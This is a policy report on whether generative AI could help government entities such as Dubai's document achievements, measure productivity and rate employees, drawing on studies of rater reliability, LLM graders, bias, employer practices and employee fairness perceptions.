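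*Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (Dellarocas, 2026) proposes limiting the evidence to formal work, such as design documents and project reviews, and excluding private messages and casual conversation. Dellarocas, a professor of information systems at Boston University, also wants AI to find people who regularly help their colleagues, partly by analysing email threads and meeting transcripts. These aims are hard to combine because colleagues often help each other in the casual messages he would exclude.

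The next step is to attach each record to an employee. This is easy with case systems, which usually identify employees by number. Minutes and letters use names, which are harder to match because one Arabic name can have several English spellings.

Even a correct match can give credit to the wrong person. If an officer spends three weeks on a file and then goes on leave, and a colleague closes it, a simple query would credit the colleague with the whole file. Software could instead use the full history to show that the first officer made 14 of the 16 entries. Someone would still have to judge how much those 14 entries contributed, since the other two might include the decision on the case.

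### Extracting achievements and matching them to targets

For each achievement an LLM finds in the written records, a well-designed tool would give the date, the employee's role, the source record and the supporting passage. Ordinary software could then check that the record exists and contains the passage.

That check would catch invented sources but not misread ones. Suppose the minutes of a March meeting record that Mariam will draft a new inspection checklist by 12 April. The LLM lists "drafted a new inspection checklist" and cites the minutes. The source is real, but it shows only that Mariam agreed to do the work. An LLM can also change "helped with" to "led". Unsupported claims like these are the main risk at this step, and the surest way to find them is to read the source. Dellarocas wants every item to link to its source so that managers can check it.

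A manager can check the achievements that the LLM lists, but would find it harder to notice any that it missed. Employees would therefore need a way to add their own.

The tool would then compare the achievements with the employee's targets. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic for numerical targets. But an LLM would have to judge which achievements count towards a target such as "improve cooperation with other entities", and it might favour documents that happen to use the word "cooperation".

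The bigger problem is useful work that doesn't fall under any target. An officer who spends February covering for a sick colleague in another unit may have done exactly what the entity needed, but a tool that sorts achievements by target would have no category for that work. Listing unmatched achievements separately would at least keep them visible.

### Adjusting for difficulty

An entity can weight one employee's files by the time they typically take, just as it can weight its total output. Suppose two permit officers each work 160 hours. Their entity estimates that a typical officer needs one hour for a simple file and four for a complex one. These estimates are called standard hours.

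| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple files (1 standard hour each) | 100 | 20 |
| Complex files (4 standard hours each) | 20 | 50 |
| Files closed | 120 | 70 |
| Standard hours completed | 180 | 220 |
| Standard hours per hour worked | 1.13 | 1.38 |

Officer A closed 71% more files, but officer B completed 22% more standard hours. The second comparison is fairer if the estimates are right.

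The result depends heavily on the weight of a complex file. If that weight is *w* standard hours, A's total is 100 + 20*w* and B's is 20 + 50*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is about 2.67, or 2 hours and 40 minutes, and B leads when *w* is higher. If complex files took only two hours, A would lead by 140 to 120.

AI could replace the two categories with an estimate for each file. A model trained on past cases could predict the hours a file needs from details such as the type of building, the number of attachments and whether neighbours objected. It could distinguish a complex file that needs two and a half hours from one that needs nine. But the model would also reproduce past inefficiency. If one team always handled a certain kind of file slowly, the model would overestimate the time those files need.

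Adjustment mainly fails when a model or a person misjudges a file's difficulty. Officers who classify their own files have a reason to call the borderline ones complex. Each simple file that B labels complex adds three unearned standard hours to B's total. If 14 of B's 50 complex files were really simple, B's total would fall to 178 and A would be ahead.

### What neither count shows

Neither total measures the quality of the officers' decisions. If applicants successfully appealed against ten of B's complex decisions, and the entity gave no credit for those files, B's total would fall to 180, the same as the other officer's. Some appeals might arrive only after the appraisal.

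Helping colleagues can make an officer look slow. Suppose A spent 20 of the 160 hours training two new officers. Any extra files the new officers closed as a result would appear under their own names. A would then have completed about 1.29 standard hours of work per hour over the remaining 140 hours, compared with 1.13 in the table.

Prevented problems are even harder to measure. An officer who notices that a form asks for the wrong building plan, and gets the form corrected, may save hundreds of applicants from a refusal, but no case system counts refusals that never happened. An LLM could find the email in which the officer reported the mistake, which would be good evidence of what the officer did. Any figure for refusals avoided would be an estimate, and the draft should present it as one.

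### Drafting the appraisal and correcting it

Once an LLM has the evidence, it can write a one-page summary or propose a score in seconds. But a summary can read equally well whether the evidence is strong or weak. Dellarocas argues that AI drafts tend towards the same confident tone, which makes poor information harder to spot. He cites no trial that tested this in appraisals, but the risk is plausible. A score can hide even more about the evidence, because 3.7 out of 5 looks the same whether it is based on 40 records or four.

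The employee and the manager then need to correct the draft. Dellarocas would show the evidence to the employee first and let the employee choose what goes into the review. That gives employees some control over their data but also lets them leave out a failed project. So the manager would also need to be able to add evidence, and the employee would need a chance to respond to it.

This last safeguard fails if people approve drafts without checking them. A manager with 15 appraisals to finish in a week may fix a few words and sign. The software could help by keeping a history of every change and leaving any disagreement visible in the final document. It could also show which sources the manager had opened, although that would be another form of monitoring.

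### Three ways to use the result

The same evidence could support three quite different systems.

| Design | What AI produces | How the rating is decided | Officers A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence tool | Records and sourced achievements, without a judgement of how good they are | The manager judges the evidence | The manager sees both totals, the weights and any successful appeals |
| AI-assisted rating | Evidence with a draft appraisal or a proposed score | The manager accepts, changes or rejects the proposal | The tool proposes a higher rating for B, and the manager can disagree |
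| Automated rating | The rating itself | It takes effect without a person's own judgement | B gets the higher rating, even if some of B's files were wrongly labelled |

A rating made with an evidence tool is also AI-assisted, since the manager sees evidence that AI produced. But the tool has its own row because its AI does not assess the employee's performance. It can still influence the rating through the records it finds or misses.

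An AI-assisted rating can become automated in practice if managers accept nearly every proposed score within a minute, because their approval then adds little. A high acceptance rate might also mean that the proposed scores are good, so an entity would need to check some of them independently to tell the difference.

Al Falasi hopes AI can document achievements and measure an individual's productivity. Documenting achievements requires only a tool that collects evidence. Measuring productivity also requires a way to weight tasks by difficulty and a rule for dividing shared work, so more can go wrong. Dellarocas favours the evidence tool and thinks AI should never generate ratings.

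### Whose output is it when an AI agent helps?

Both officers in the example did their own work. Suppose a third officer, C, has an AI agent that checks attachments, compares plans with the building rules and drafts decisions. C reviews the drafts, corrects some and closes files worth 400 standard hours in the same 160 hours.

The entity has produced 400 standard hours of output regardless of who gets the credit. Crediting C with all of it in the appraisal would partly reward C for having a good agent. But leaving out the agent's share entirely would ignore C's skill in spotting wrong drafts and the fact that C is still accountable for the decisions.

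If every officer has the same AI agent, the entity can lower the standard hours accordingly and compare people on equal terms. That doesn't work when some units have better tools than others. It also gives no credit to whoever built the agent, who is in the same position as the IT specialist who shortens a renewal form.

In AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), 63% of business leaders surveyed in Singapore said it had become harder to judge an employee's original contribution. The survey covered 200 directors and senior managers at companies with at least 500 employees. It was commissioned by monday.com, which has an interest in the result because it sells a platform for managing work.

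Chris Jordan, monday.com's manager for Singapore, suggests recording the brief, the main decisions and AI's contribution in one place as the work happens, and making one person accountable for each AI agent. Managers could then see who framed the problem, who challenged the AI's output and who made the final decision. For officer C, this would mean recording which drafts C changed and why, though the record would not show how much those changes were worth.

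An AI assistant can sometimes produce a record of an employee's work. In a commentary for Fortune (2025), one user said the AI used on a project gave them a detailed map of their ideas, revisions and decisions. This is one person's experience, and an assistant's log would miss anything that person worked out away from the screen.

Measuring how much employees use AI is easier than measuring their work, but it is a poor substitute. At Meta, which owns Facebook, the performance management system included employees' token counts among hundreds of figures. Tokens are the small pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes. Some employees started using up tokens to look productive, according to Long's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准* ("Meta adjusts its AI appraisal standards", 2026).

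In September 2026, Meta told its engineers that it would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to judge their impact. In a memo, it told managers to look at the quality and speed of the work and the complexity of the problems. AI agents had assisted with 93% of code changes by then, so using AI no longer set anyone apart. Meta called the guidance a clarification and told WIRED that it had always judged people by their contributions, but some employees disputed that (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*).

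Other employers may be making the same mistake. In the Singapore survey, 87% of leaders had already changed how they evaluate staff. Of those, 75% gave more weight to how often an employee used AI, but only 63% did so for critical thinking.

Governments also face this problem as their staff start using these tools. About 80% of Singapore's 150,000 public officers had used the government's AI chatbot by November 2025, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (2025). The government now plans to create a register of public officers' AI agents, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). A register could help link an agent's work to an officer, but it would not show how to share the credit.

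### What employers do now

Many companies already use software to manage staff, but much of it is simpler than the system described above. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management, meaning software that fully or partly automates a manager's tasks. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) contains the full results.

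In the United States, 90% of managers reported that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Tools for evaluating workers were about as common as the other kinds in the United States, but only 35% of managers in the European countries and 11% in Japan reported having them, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

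These figures do not show how many firms let AI rate their staff, because the OECD's broad definition included tools that only collect data and tools without any AI. Its four types of evaluation tool were for setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and maintaining a leaderboard, not for drafting appraisals. Firms were also more cautious about penalties than rewards. Across all six countries, 23% had tools for rewarding good work and 14% for sanctioning poor work.

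About 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used them had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability for a wrong decision (28%), followed by trouble understanding the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health (27% each). The survey recorded managers' opinions, so it cannot show whether their decisions improved or what their employees thought of them.

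More recent surveys asked about appraisals directly. One found that 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* (2026). A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, so it isn't clear that the practice is spreading. A survey of more than 1,300 HR professionals in Europe and North America by Lattice, which sells HR software, suggests that many organisations already use AI for reviews, according to Veloso's *HR leaders grapple with AI ethics & performance reviews* (2026).

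Large banks provide the clearest examples. In October 2025, Citi launched a tool that gathers information about an employee from the bank's systems and drafts the manager's evaluation. Citi's head of total rewards told HR Dive that managers remain fully responsible for the final version. Employees can opt out, and fewer than 1% had done so. She took this as a sign that they were comfortable with the tool, but some may have taken part only because they didn't want their manager to see them refuse.

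Citi also lets employees use AI to draft their self-evaluations. A manager's AI tool could therefore summarise claims that another AI tool wrote, which is one more reason to trace each achievement to an original record.

JPMorgan Chase lets staff use its in-house AI to draft performance reviews from their own prompts, but staff remain responsible for the text. The bank has told them not to use the tool for decisions about pay or promotion, according to FStech's *JPMorgan Chase allows staff to use in-house AI to draft performance reviews*. That rule may be hard to follow fully if the people who decide on promotions read the reviews.

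Meta's AI Performance Assistant is closer to the record of achievements that Al Falasi described. Meta introduced it to help staff track their contributions during the year and draft summaries, People Matters reports. At Boston Consulting Group, an AI assistant reportedly cut the time spent writing reviews by 40%, according to Dellarocas, though saving time does not make reviews more accurate.

Some public institutions allow similar uses. In *How Managers Can Use AI to Support Employee Appraisals* (2026), UNC Charlotte, an American state university, encourages managers to use Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot to summarise accomplishments and organise their notes. The University of Michigan also lets supervisors use AI for evaluations, but holds them responsible for accuracy and fairness. All these employers describe using AI to help with evidence or drafting, and none describes using it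 to rate employees automatically.

### The US government's "What did you do last week?" emails

In 2025, the US federal government tried a much cruder way of collecting achievements. On Saturday 22 February, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central HR agency, emailed federal employees to ask for about five bullet points on what they had accomplished the previous week. Employees had until the end of Monday to reply and copy in their manager.

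Elon Musk, who led the government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, posted on X that he would treat silence as a resignation, but the email contained no such threat. OPM's follow-up memo, Ezell (2025), *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?*, left it to each agency to review the replies and decide what to do about employees who did not answer. According to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, some agencies told staff not to reply, and the White House accepted this. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a second email on 28 February made the request weekly.

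AI's role is less certain. NBC Bay Area carried a report, based on three unnamed sources, that the replies would go into an LLM to determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". According to Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses* (2025), Musk denied that an LLM would process them.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, partly confirmed that AI had played a role. In FedScoop's *OPM's Scott Kupor*, he described its use as "very light", probably for summaries, and was not sure there had been any deep analysis. He became director in July 2025, months after the first emails, so he may not have known everything that happened. His account neither supports nor rules out the claim that AI decided whose job was necessary.

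Even a very good LLM would have had little information for judging an employee's work. The email told employees not to send links or attachments, so a reader could not check a bullet point against its source from the reply alone. The email also did not ask about targets or how difficult the work was. An employee who wrote well could appear to have had a better week than one who had done more.

In a Los Angeles Times opinion piece (2025), a doctor who treats veterans wondered whether to list the patients in their care or whatever the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) might consider important. One patient was a 70-year-old man with a kidney transplant. A bullet point could mention his treatment but could hardly show how difficult it was or how well the doctor had provided it.

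OPM stopped managing the process in August 2025. In FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets 'five bullets' emails for federal workers*, Kupor explained that managers were responsible for knowing what their teams were working on and had many other ways to find out.

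## Would AI ratings be more accurate than managers' ratings?

AI can rate some individual pieces of work about as accurately as people can, and it does clearly better when it has reliable counts. There seems to be no published test of whether it can judge a whole year of someone's work better than their manager can. Managers' ratings are not a very high standard to beat, because two managers who know the same employee often disagree.

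### How far two managers agree

Researchers measure how consistent ratings are by calculating the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. This correlation is called interrater reliability. A value of 1 means one supervisor's ratings predict the other's perfectly, and 0 means they don't predict them at all.

For many years, the usual estimate of agreement between supervisors rating the same employee was 0.52, from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996). *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 132 samples and found a higher average of 0.65. Agreement was lower for managerial jobs (0.57) than for other jobs (0.68).

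Supervisors seem to agree less with each other when their ratings have consequences. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) included only cases where both raters directly supervised the employee. Reliability was 0.60 for ratings used by employers in practice and 0.67 for ratings collected by researchers. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) found a wider gap, with 0.45 for administrative ratings and 0.61 for research ratings. Dubai's appraisals affect promotion and dismissal, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how reliable its managers' ratings are.

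A simple formula converts reliability into points on the rating scale:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a reliability of 0.65. The standard error is then 0.7 × √0.35, or about 0.41 points. So about two-thirds of the time, one manager's rating will be within 0.41 points of the average that many similar managers would give the same employee.

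| Estimate | Reliability | Standard error | 95% of ratings fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salgado and Moscoso, administrative ratings | 0.45 | 0.52 | ±1.02 points |
| Viswesvaran and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.48 | ±0.95 points |
| Speer and colleagues, ratings used in practice | 0.60 | 0.44 | ±0.87 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.41 | ±0.81 points |

Even with the highest of these figures, small differences between employees' ratings don't mean much. If one manager gives an employee 3.5 and another manager gives a different employee 3.0, there is about a one in four chance that a large panel of managers would rate the second employee higher. That assumes normally distributed errors and no other information about the two employees.

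### How much of a rating depends on the manager

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers. Each manager was rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The raters' own tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one of the two data sets and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%.

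Some of that variation may be useful information. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues give the example of an employee whom one supervisor mostly sees with clients and another mostly sees organising logistics. If the employee is better with clients, the two supervisors should give different ratings, and both could be right.

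In the researchers' own data from British organisations, differences between raters still explained about half or more of the variation in ratings. But when they treated just over a third of it as real differences in what the supervisors had seen, the estimated reliability rose considerably. They took that proportion from research on assessment centres, where trained assessors watch people do set exercises, so it may not apply to ordinary appraisals.

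Jackson and colleagues also cite a provisional reliability of about 0.80 from fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically watched the same person at the same time. This somewhat supports Al Falasi's hope for better proof of achievements. If managers disagree partly because they have seen different work, a shared record of the year could bring their ratings closer together, though it wouldn't help with a manager who is strict with everyone.

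Employees and their managers agree about performance even less than two managers do. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a review covering nearly 38,000 people, found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings. Part of the gap may come from work the manager never saw, and part from employees overrating themselves, which a long list of achievements might make worse.

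### When employees know who will rate them

Ratings can also be wrong because employees try to influence them. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 3,785 junior civil servants in two Chinese provinces. The civil servants were graduates on two-year contracts, and a good evaluation could help them get a permanent post.

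Each civil servant had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose one of them as the evaluator. Two-thirds of the civil servants learned at the start of the year which supervisor it would be, and the rest found out only at the end. The researchers did not tell the supervisors whether they had been chosen.

When civil servants knew which supervisor was the evaluator, that supervisor rated them 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale (0.24 standard deviations) than the other supervisor did. There was no significant gap when they didn't know. The researchers had chosen the evaluator at random, so the gap probably came from how the civil servants behaved. They put more effort into tasks that the evaluator had assigned, and there were signs of flattery, though the researchers could not measure flattery directly.

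Hiding the evaluator's identity also seems to have improved the work. Colleagues, whose opinions did not count towards promotion, gave civil servants whose evaluator was hidden ratings 0.22 points higher. These civil servants also earned 2.3% more per month, which reflected bonuses for things like attendance and overtime. About a quarter of the civil servants left the study early, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but the proportion was similar in both groups.

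This is good evidence that managers can give higher ratings to employees who please them. Personal favours wouldn't affect an AI tool's ratings, but employees could still shift their effort towards what they know the tool counts. For example, an inspector might write longer notes and make fewer follow-up visits. Keeping the tool's criteria secret would make this harder, but it would also make ratings harder to explain or challenge.

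### AI does best when there is something to count

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) compared human raters with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, by giving both the same information. The employees were online workers who had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Raters received a worker's score on one randomly chosen page, along with the average worker's score of 42.5%, and estimated the percentage the worker got right across all ten pages.

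Suppose a worker got three out of ten on the page. The best estimate is higher than 30%, because the page may have been an unusually hard one and most workers do better than that. GPT-5-mini's ratings closely followed a simple rule, which in this case gives about 36%:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × page score in percent

The human raters would also have given this worker about 36% on average, but their individual ratings varied widely. The page score and whether the rating affected the worker's pay together explained 27% of the variation in human ratings, compared with 99% for the AI's.

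Human raters also gave almost ten points more for the same page score when the rating determined the worker's bonus, while GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change. GPT-5-mini's average error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' when no bonus was at stake and about 13 points smaller when one was.

This is the best evidence for Al Falasi's hope of more exact measurement. But everyone in the experiment did the same task, and the right answers were known. For real jobs, an entity would first have to adjust for difficulty and shared work, which may be hard to get right. Also, if a one-line formula describes the AI's ratings almost perfectly, ordinary software could have produced them.

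### Without a clear standard, AI can be as lenient as managers

Rilke and Sliwka also had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. On a general five-point scale, it put about 60% of them in the middle category, "meets expectations", and hardly used the lowest two. Managers' ratings of their staff are often distributed in much the same way.

The researchers then told the model to give the lowest rating to the worst fifth, or about 100 people. It gave that rating to 0.2%, or about one person. Asking it to rate five chief executives at a time raised this only to 0.8%. Rilke and Sliwka think the model probably learned this leniency from the human writing it was trained on, since people tend to avoid harsh public judgements.

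GPT-5-mini did better with job applications of five known quality levels. When it rated five applications together and had to sort them into fifths, it used each rating about 20% of the time. However, it had written the applications itself, so it may have found their quality easier to recognise than that of applications written by people.

AI can also be stricter than people. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), human managers rated 46% of workers "advanced", but two AI systems gave that rating to about 1%. A tool could therefore raise or lower ratings across a whole government, depending on its model and instructions. DGHR would need to check for such a shift before comparing the new ratings with earlier ones.

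### How well AI rates written work

Much government work produces reports, letters and decisions rather than numbers. *From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) compared several LLMs with human raters on 744 pieces of written work, using the combined judgement of outside experts as the standard. The best model's ratings correlated with the experts' judgement at 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the pooled ratings of the other human raters.

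Those figures mean that the best model's ratings accounted for about 38% of the variation in the experts' scores, compared with 25% for the human raters'. AI did clearly better, but even the best model's ratings left most of the variation unexplained. The newer models were also less prone than GPT-4 to the halo effect, where one good quality raises the scores for everything else.

In other tests, AI has come closer to the level of human experts. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on realistic professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of AI-produced work for the first time. Few managers could spend that long on everything an employee produced in a year, so AI might assess more of the work, even if it judged each piece slightly less well.

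AI graders do better with specific criteria. *PRBench* (2025) asked AI models and experts whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each item on a detailed checklist. Two of the three models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 and 0.59 on a scale that corrects for chance). *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, found that a checklist written for the task did the most to bring automatic grades closer to human ones.

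Criteria alone don't guarantee a good result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o grade AI-written answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, using the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o scored every paper higher than the official committee did. It gave the best paper 90 points and gave 85 to one that the committee considered much worse, overlooking many legal and logical weaknesses. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why an entity should test a tool on weak work as well as good work.

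This matters for how Dubai would write its appraisal criteria. An AI tool can check a criterion such as "The reply answers the applicant's question and cites the correct rule". For a trait such as being "objective and logical", which appears in the federal system, the tool's rating would depend on a guess about what the government means, as a manager's would.

### Consistent scores can still be wrong

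Ratings are reliable if they agree when repeated, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. An AI tool that marks down short reports might give one of them 3.2 out of 5 every time, even though experts would give it 4.5. Running the tool a hundred times would show excellent reliability but would not reveal the mistake.

In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs to score 58 journal articles from a British university department and compared the scores with the department's own ratings. The scores were moderately similar, even when the models saw only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues concluded that the models were guessing the quality rather than evaluating the research.

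A good guess is enough for some purposes, such as estimating the average quality of many articles, but it is much less suitable for rating one employee. If policy papers on fashionable subjects are usually good, a tool may give a bad one a high score because of its subject. Similarly, an employee who writes an excellent paper with a dull title could get too low a score.

Agreement between several AI models doesn't solve this, because models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) tested older models on themes in written text. Two AI models agreed with each other 87% of the time, but several models agreed with human raters only 76% to 79% of the time. A better test would compare the tool's scores with those of experts who had read the work but not seen the AI's scores.

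Human experts are an imperfect standard too. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), which tested AI on German tax law exams, three human graders agreed completely in only 3 of 20 cases, though the automated grader's scores were quite close to the average of theirs. An entity that tested its tool against a single expert could mistake that expert's habits for the right answer.

### When employees write with AI

An AI tool may favour text written by AI, especially its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that eight of nine LLMs preferred CVs they had written to equivalent ones written by people, by margins of 26% to 98%.

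This would matter a great deal if employees used AI to describe their achievements. Suppose two permit officers have done equally good work. One writes her own summary, and the other has his written by the model that the entity uses for ratings. The second officer could get a higher score because of the software he used. To reduce this risk, a tool could check each claim against the original case record and give no credit for how well the summary is written.

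AI may also be less accurate at rating text written by AI. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human expert in grading German legal answers. It passed for answers written by people but failed for those written by LLMs. The correlation between the AI's and the humans' grades for whether an answer reached the correct result fell from 0.76 for human-written answers to 0.62 for LLM-written ones. There were few human graders, so the exact figures are uncertain.

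People have the opposite bias in some cases. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked profiles that showed how accurate other workers had been and how much those workers had relied on AI. They gave lower rankings to those who had relied on it more. They may have been predicting who would do well later, since they earned money for good predictions. But a manager who thinks this way could mark down an employee for using a tool that DGHR encourages staff to use.

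LLMs used as judges also tend to prefer longer text. An employee who describes one project in three paragraphs might therefore get more credit than a colleague who describes it in two sentences. Entities could test for this by padding a sample of summaries without adding facts and checking that the scores stay the same.

Language could be another source of error in Dubai, where government employees work in both Arabic and English. Most LLMs have learned from far more English text than Arabic, so they may miss details in an Arabic report or judge its style by English conventions. There seems to be little published evidence on whether they give the same work the same appraisal score in both languages. DGHR could have professional translators prepare Arabic and English versions of several hundred work records, then compare the scores. The records would need to include informal Arabic and documents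 that mix the two languages, because employees don't write everything in formal prose.

### Bias against groups and learning from past ratings

There is also little direct evidence on whether AI appraisals are biased by gender or nationality. The closest figures come from hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, a study by the HR software company Eightfold AI, tested models on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. It compared groups using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selected 50% of one group and 40% of another, the second group's ratio would be 0.8.

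The lowest ratio between racial groups was 0.809 or less for general-purpose LLMs and 0.957 for Eightfold's own product. This shows that two tools given the same candidates can affect groups quite differently. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove bias by itself, because the groups may have had different qualifications, and Eightfold has an obvious interest in the comparison.

A foreign employee in Dubai can lose their job over a single bottom rating, so an entity would need to check how often a tool wrongly gave that rating to employees in each group.

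A tool trained on past appraisals would also tend to reproduce any bias in them. Suppose two groups of employees do equally good work, but managers have given one group an average of 3.6 and the other 3.3. A model trained to predict those ratings will match them more closely if it learns to give the second group 0.3 points less.

Removing nationality or gender from the data may not fix this, because an employee's contract, university or language could still partly reveal them. The model could also learn to give everyone in a certain team low ratings because their manager was strict. It would look accurate when tested on other past ratings, since those contain the same bias. To detect the bias, the entity would need several experts to rate the same work again without knowing whose it was.

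### What AI and managers each do better

The strongest argument for AI is that it can apply one standard to everyone. An employee's rating would depend less on which manager they have, and the AI would not favor friends or inflate a rating to avoid an awkward conversation. It could also read far more of the year's work than a manager could. A government entity can test the AI on thousands of cases before using it, which would be impossible with a manager.

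The strongest argument for managers is that they know things not in the records. They may know that a project failed because another entity withdrew, or that a quiet employee kept a difficult team together. They can also ask questions. The AI experiments mostly used separate pieces of work or simple tasks with clear instructions, where this kind of knowledge matters much less than in a year-long appraisal.

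AI mistakes are also more likely to affect many people in the same way. A strict manager may harm the careers of ten employees, while a tool that gives too little weight to inspection work could harm the careers of every inspector in the government. But one error in a tool might be easier to find and correct than hundreds of different habits among managers.

For now, AI ratings are probably more accurate for work that is countable and similar across employees, or for written work that can be checked against specific criteria. Managers are probably still better at judging cooperation, leadership and unusual circumstances. Most jobs involve some of each, so combining the two kinds of rating seems more promising than relying on one.

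### Combining a manager's rating with an AI score

Averaging two ratings improves accuracy if they tend to be wrong in different ways. Suppose human ratings have a correlation of 0.50 with expert judgement and AI scores have a correlation of 0.62, as in the study by Li and colleagues. If *r* is the correlation between the human and AI ratings, and both have the same spread, the correlation of their average with expert judgement is:

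(0.50 + 0.62) ÷ √(2 + 2*r*)

The result is about 0.67 if *r* is 0.4, better than either score alone, but 0.59 if *r* is 0.8, worse than the AI score alone. The average beats the AI score only when *r* is below about 0.63.

Managers who defer to AI add less independent information to the rating. A manager who sees a proposed score of 3.8 may start from that number and change it only slightly. If managers copied the AI's score, it would look as though two judges had agreed, but the final rating would be no more accurate than the AI's.

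There is little direct evidence on this from appraisals. In the 2025 experiment where human managers rated 46% of workers "advanced", another group of managers received an AI recommendation before rating anyone. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* describes their ratings as closer to the AI's. This suggests that a recommendation can influence managers, but it doesn't show whether their ratings become more accurate. The task was also much simpler than a year of government work.

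One way to limit deference is to have managers record their own rating before seeing the AI score. They could still use a record of the employee's work, as long as it didn't include a proposed score. A large gap between the two ratings would be a reason to look at the evidence again. This would take longer than approving a draft, so it would lose some of the time saved that makes AI attractive.

Another option is to have a second manager rate each employee. If one manager's rating has a reliability of 0.65, the average of two equally reliable and independent managers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.79 (2 × 0.65 ÷ 1.65). The second manager would have to know the employee's work well, and such a manager may be hard to find in a small unit. Where there is one, an AI tool should have to be more accurate than the two managers' average, not just one manager's rating.

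## How do employees respond to being assessed by AI?

People usually see an assessment by AI as less fair than the same assessment by a person, so an AI-assisted appraisal could cause disagreements as well as settle them. It could also change how employees do their work and how they describe it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, Europe and China, and hardly any of it concerns Gulf employees.

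### Why AI assessment can seem less fair

The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026), which covers 73 samples and 24,578 people. People reported less fairness and less trust when algorithms made personnel decisions. Their reactions varied with the extent of the decision and the type of interaction.

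Newman, Fast and Harmon argue in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* that people find decisions about employees less fair when an algorithm makes them, because they expect it to turn a person into numbers and then judge the numbers out of context. In one of their experiments, 199 working adults read about a company that promoted or laid off half its staff. They rated the process 4.21 out of 7 for fairness when an algorithm chose the employees and 4.92 when managers did.

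The participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0), but that it paid less attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude. Adding more data to an appraisal tool therefore might not make it seem fairer.

In another of these experiments, students read about a company that based performance reviews on sales figures, customer surveys and short videos in which employees explained their year. They rated the process 3.87 for fairness when an algorithm did the review and 4.35 when a manager did, although both had the same information. Letting employees explain themselves may help, but the students still rated the algorithm's review as less fair.

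The gap was much smaller among people with a more direct stake. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a large American university about a possible new process for deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. The employees gave every version fairly low ratings, with 3.35 for an algorithm and 3.52 for a human resources team. The kind of information used made slightly more difference, as they rated a process based on numbers, such as hours worked, 3.30 and one based on qualities such as leadership 3.58.

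The order in which people and software contribute also seems to matter. In an experiment about annual bonuses, some participants read that an algorithm set the amounts and staff could adjust them by up to 10%. Others read that staff set the amounts and could consult an algorithm. Participants considered processes led by people fairer than those led by an algorithm.

Both arrangements would count as AI-assisted if DGHR used them for ratings, but employees would probably accept the second more readily. Having managers record their own rating before they see an AI score fits that pattern.

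### When employees might prefer AI

People tend to regard AI as more impartial than a person. In experiments on allocating scarce resources, participants still preferred a human decision-maker, but they preferred AI when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. An employee who believes their manager has favourites might therefore welcome an AI score that a colleague who trusts their manager would resent.

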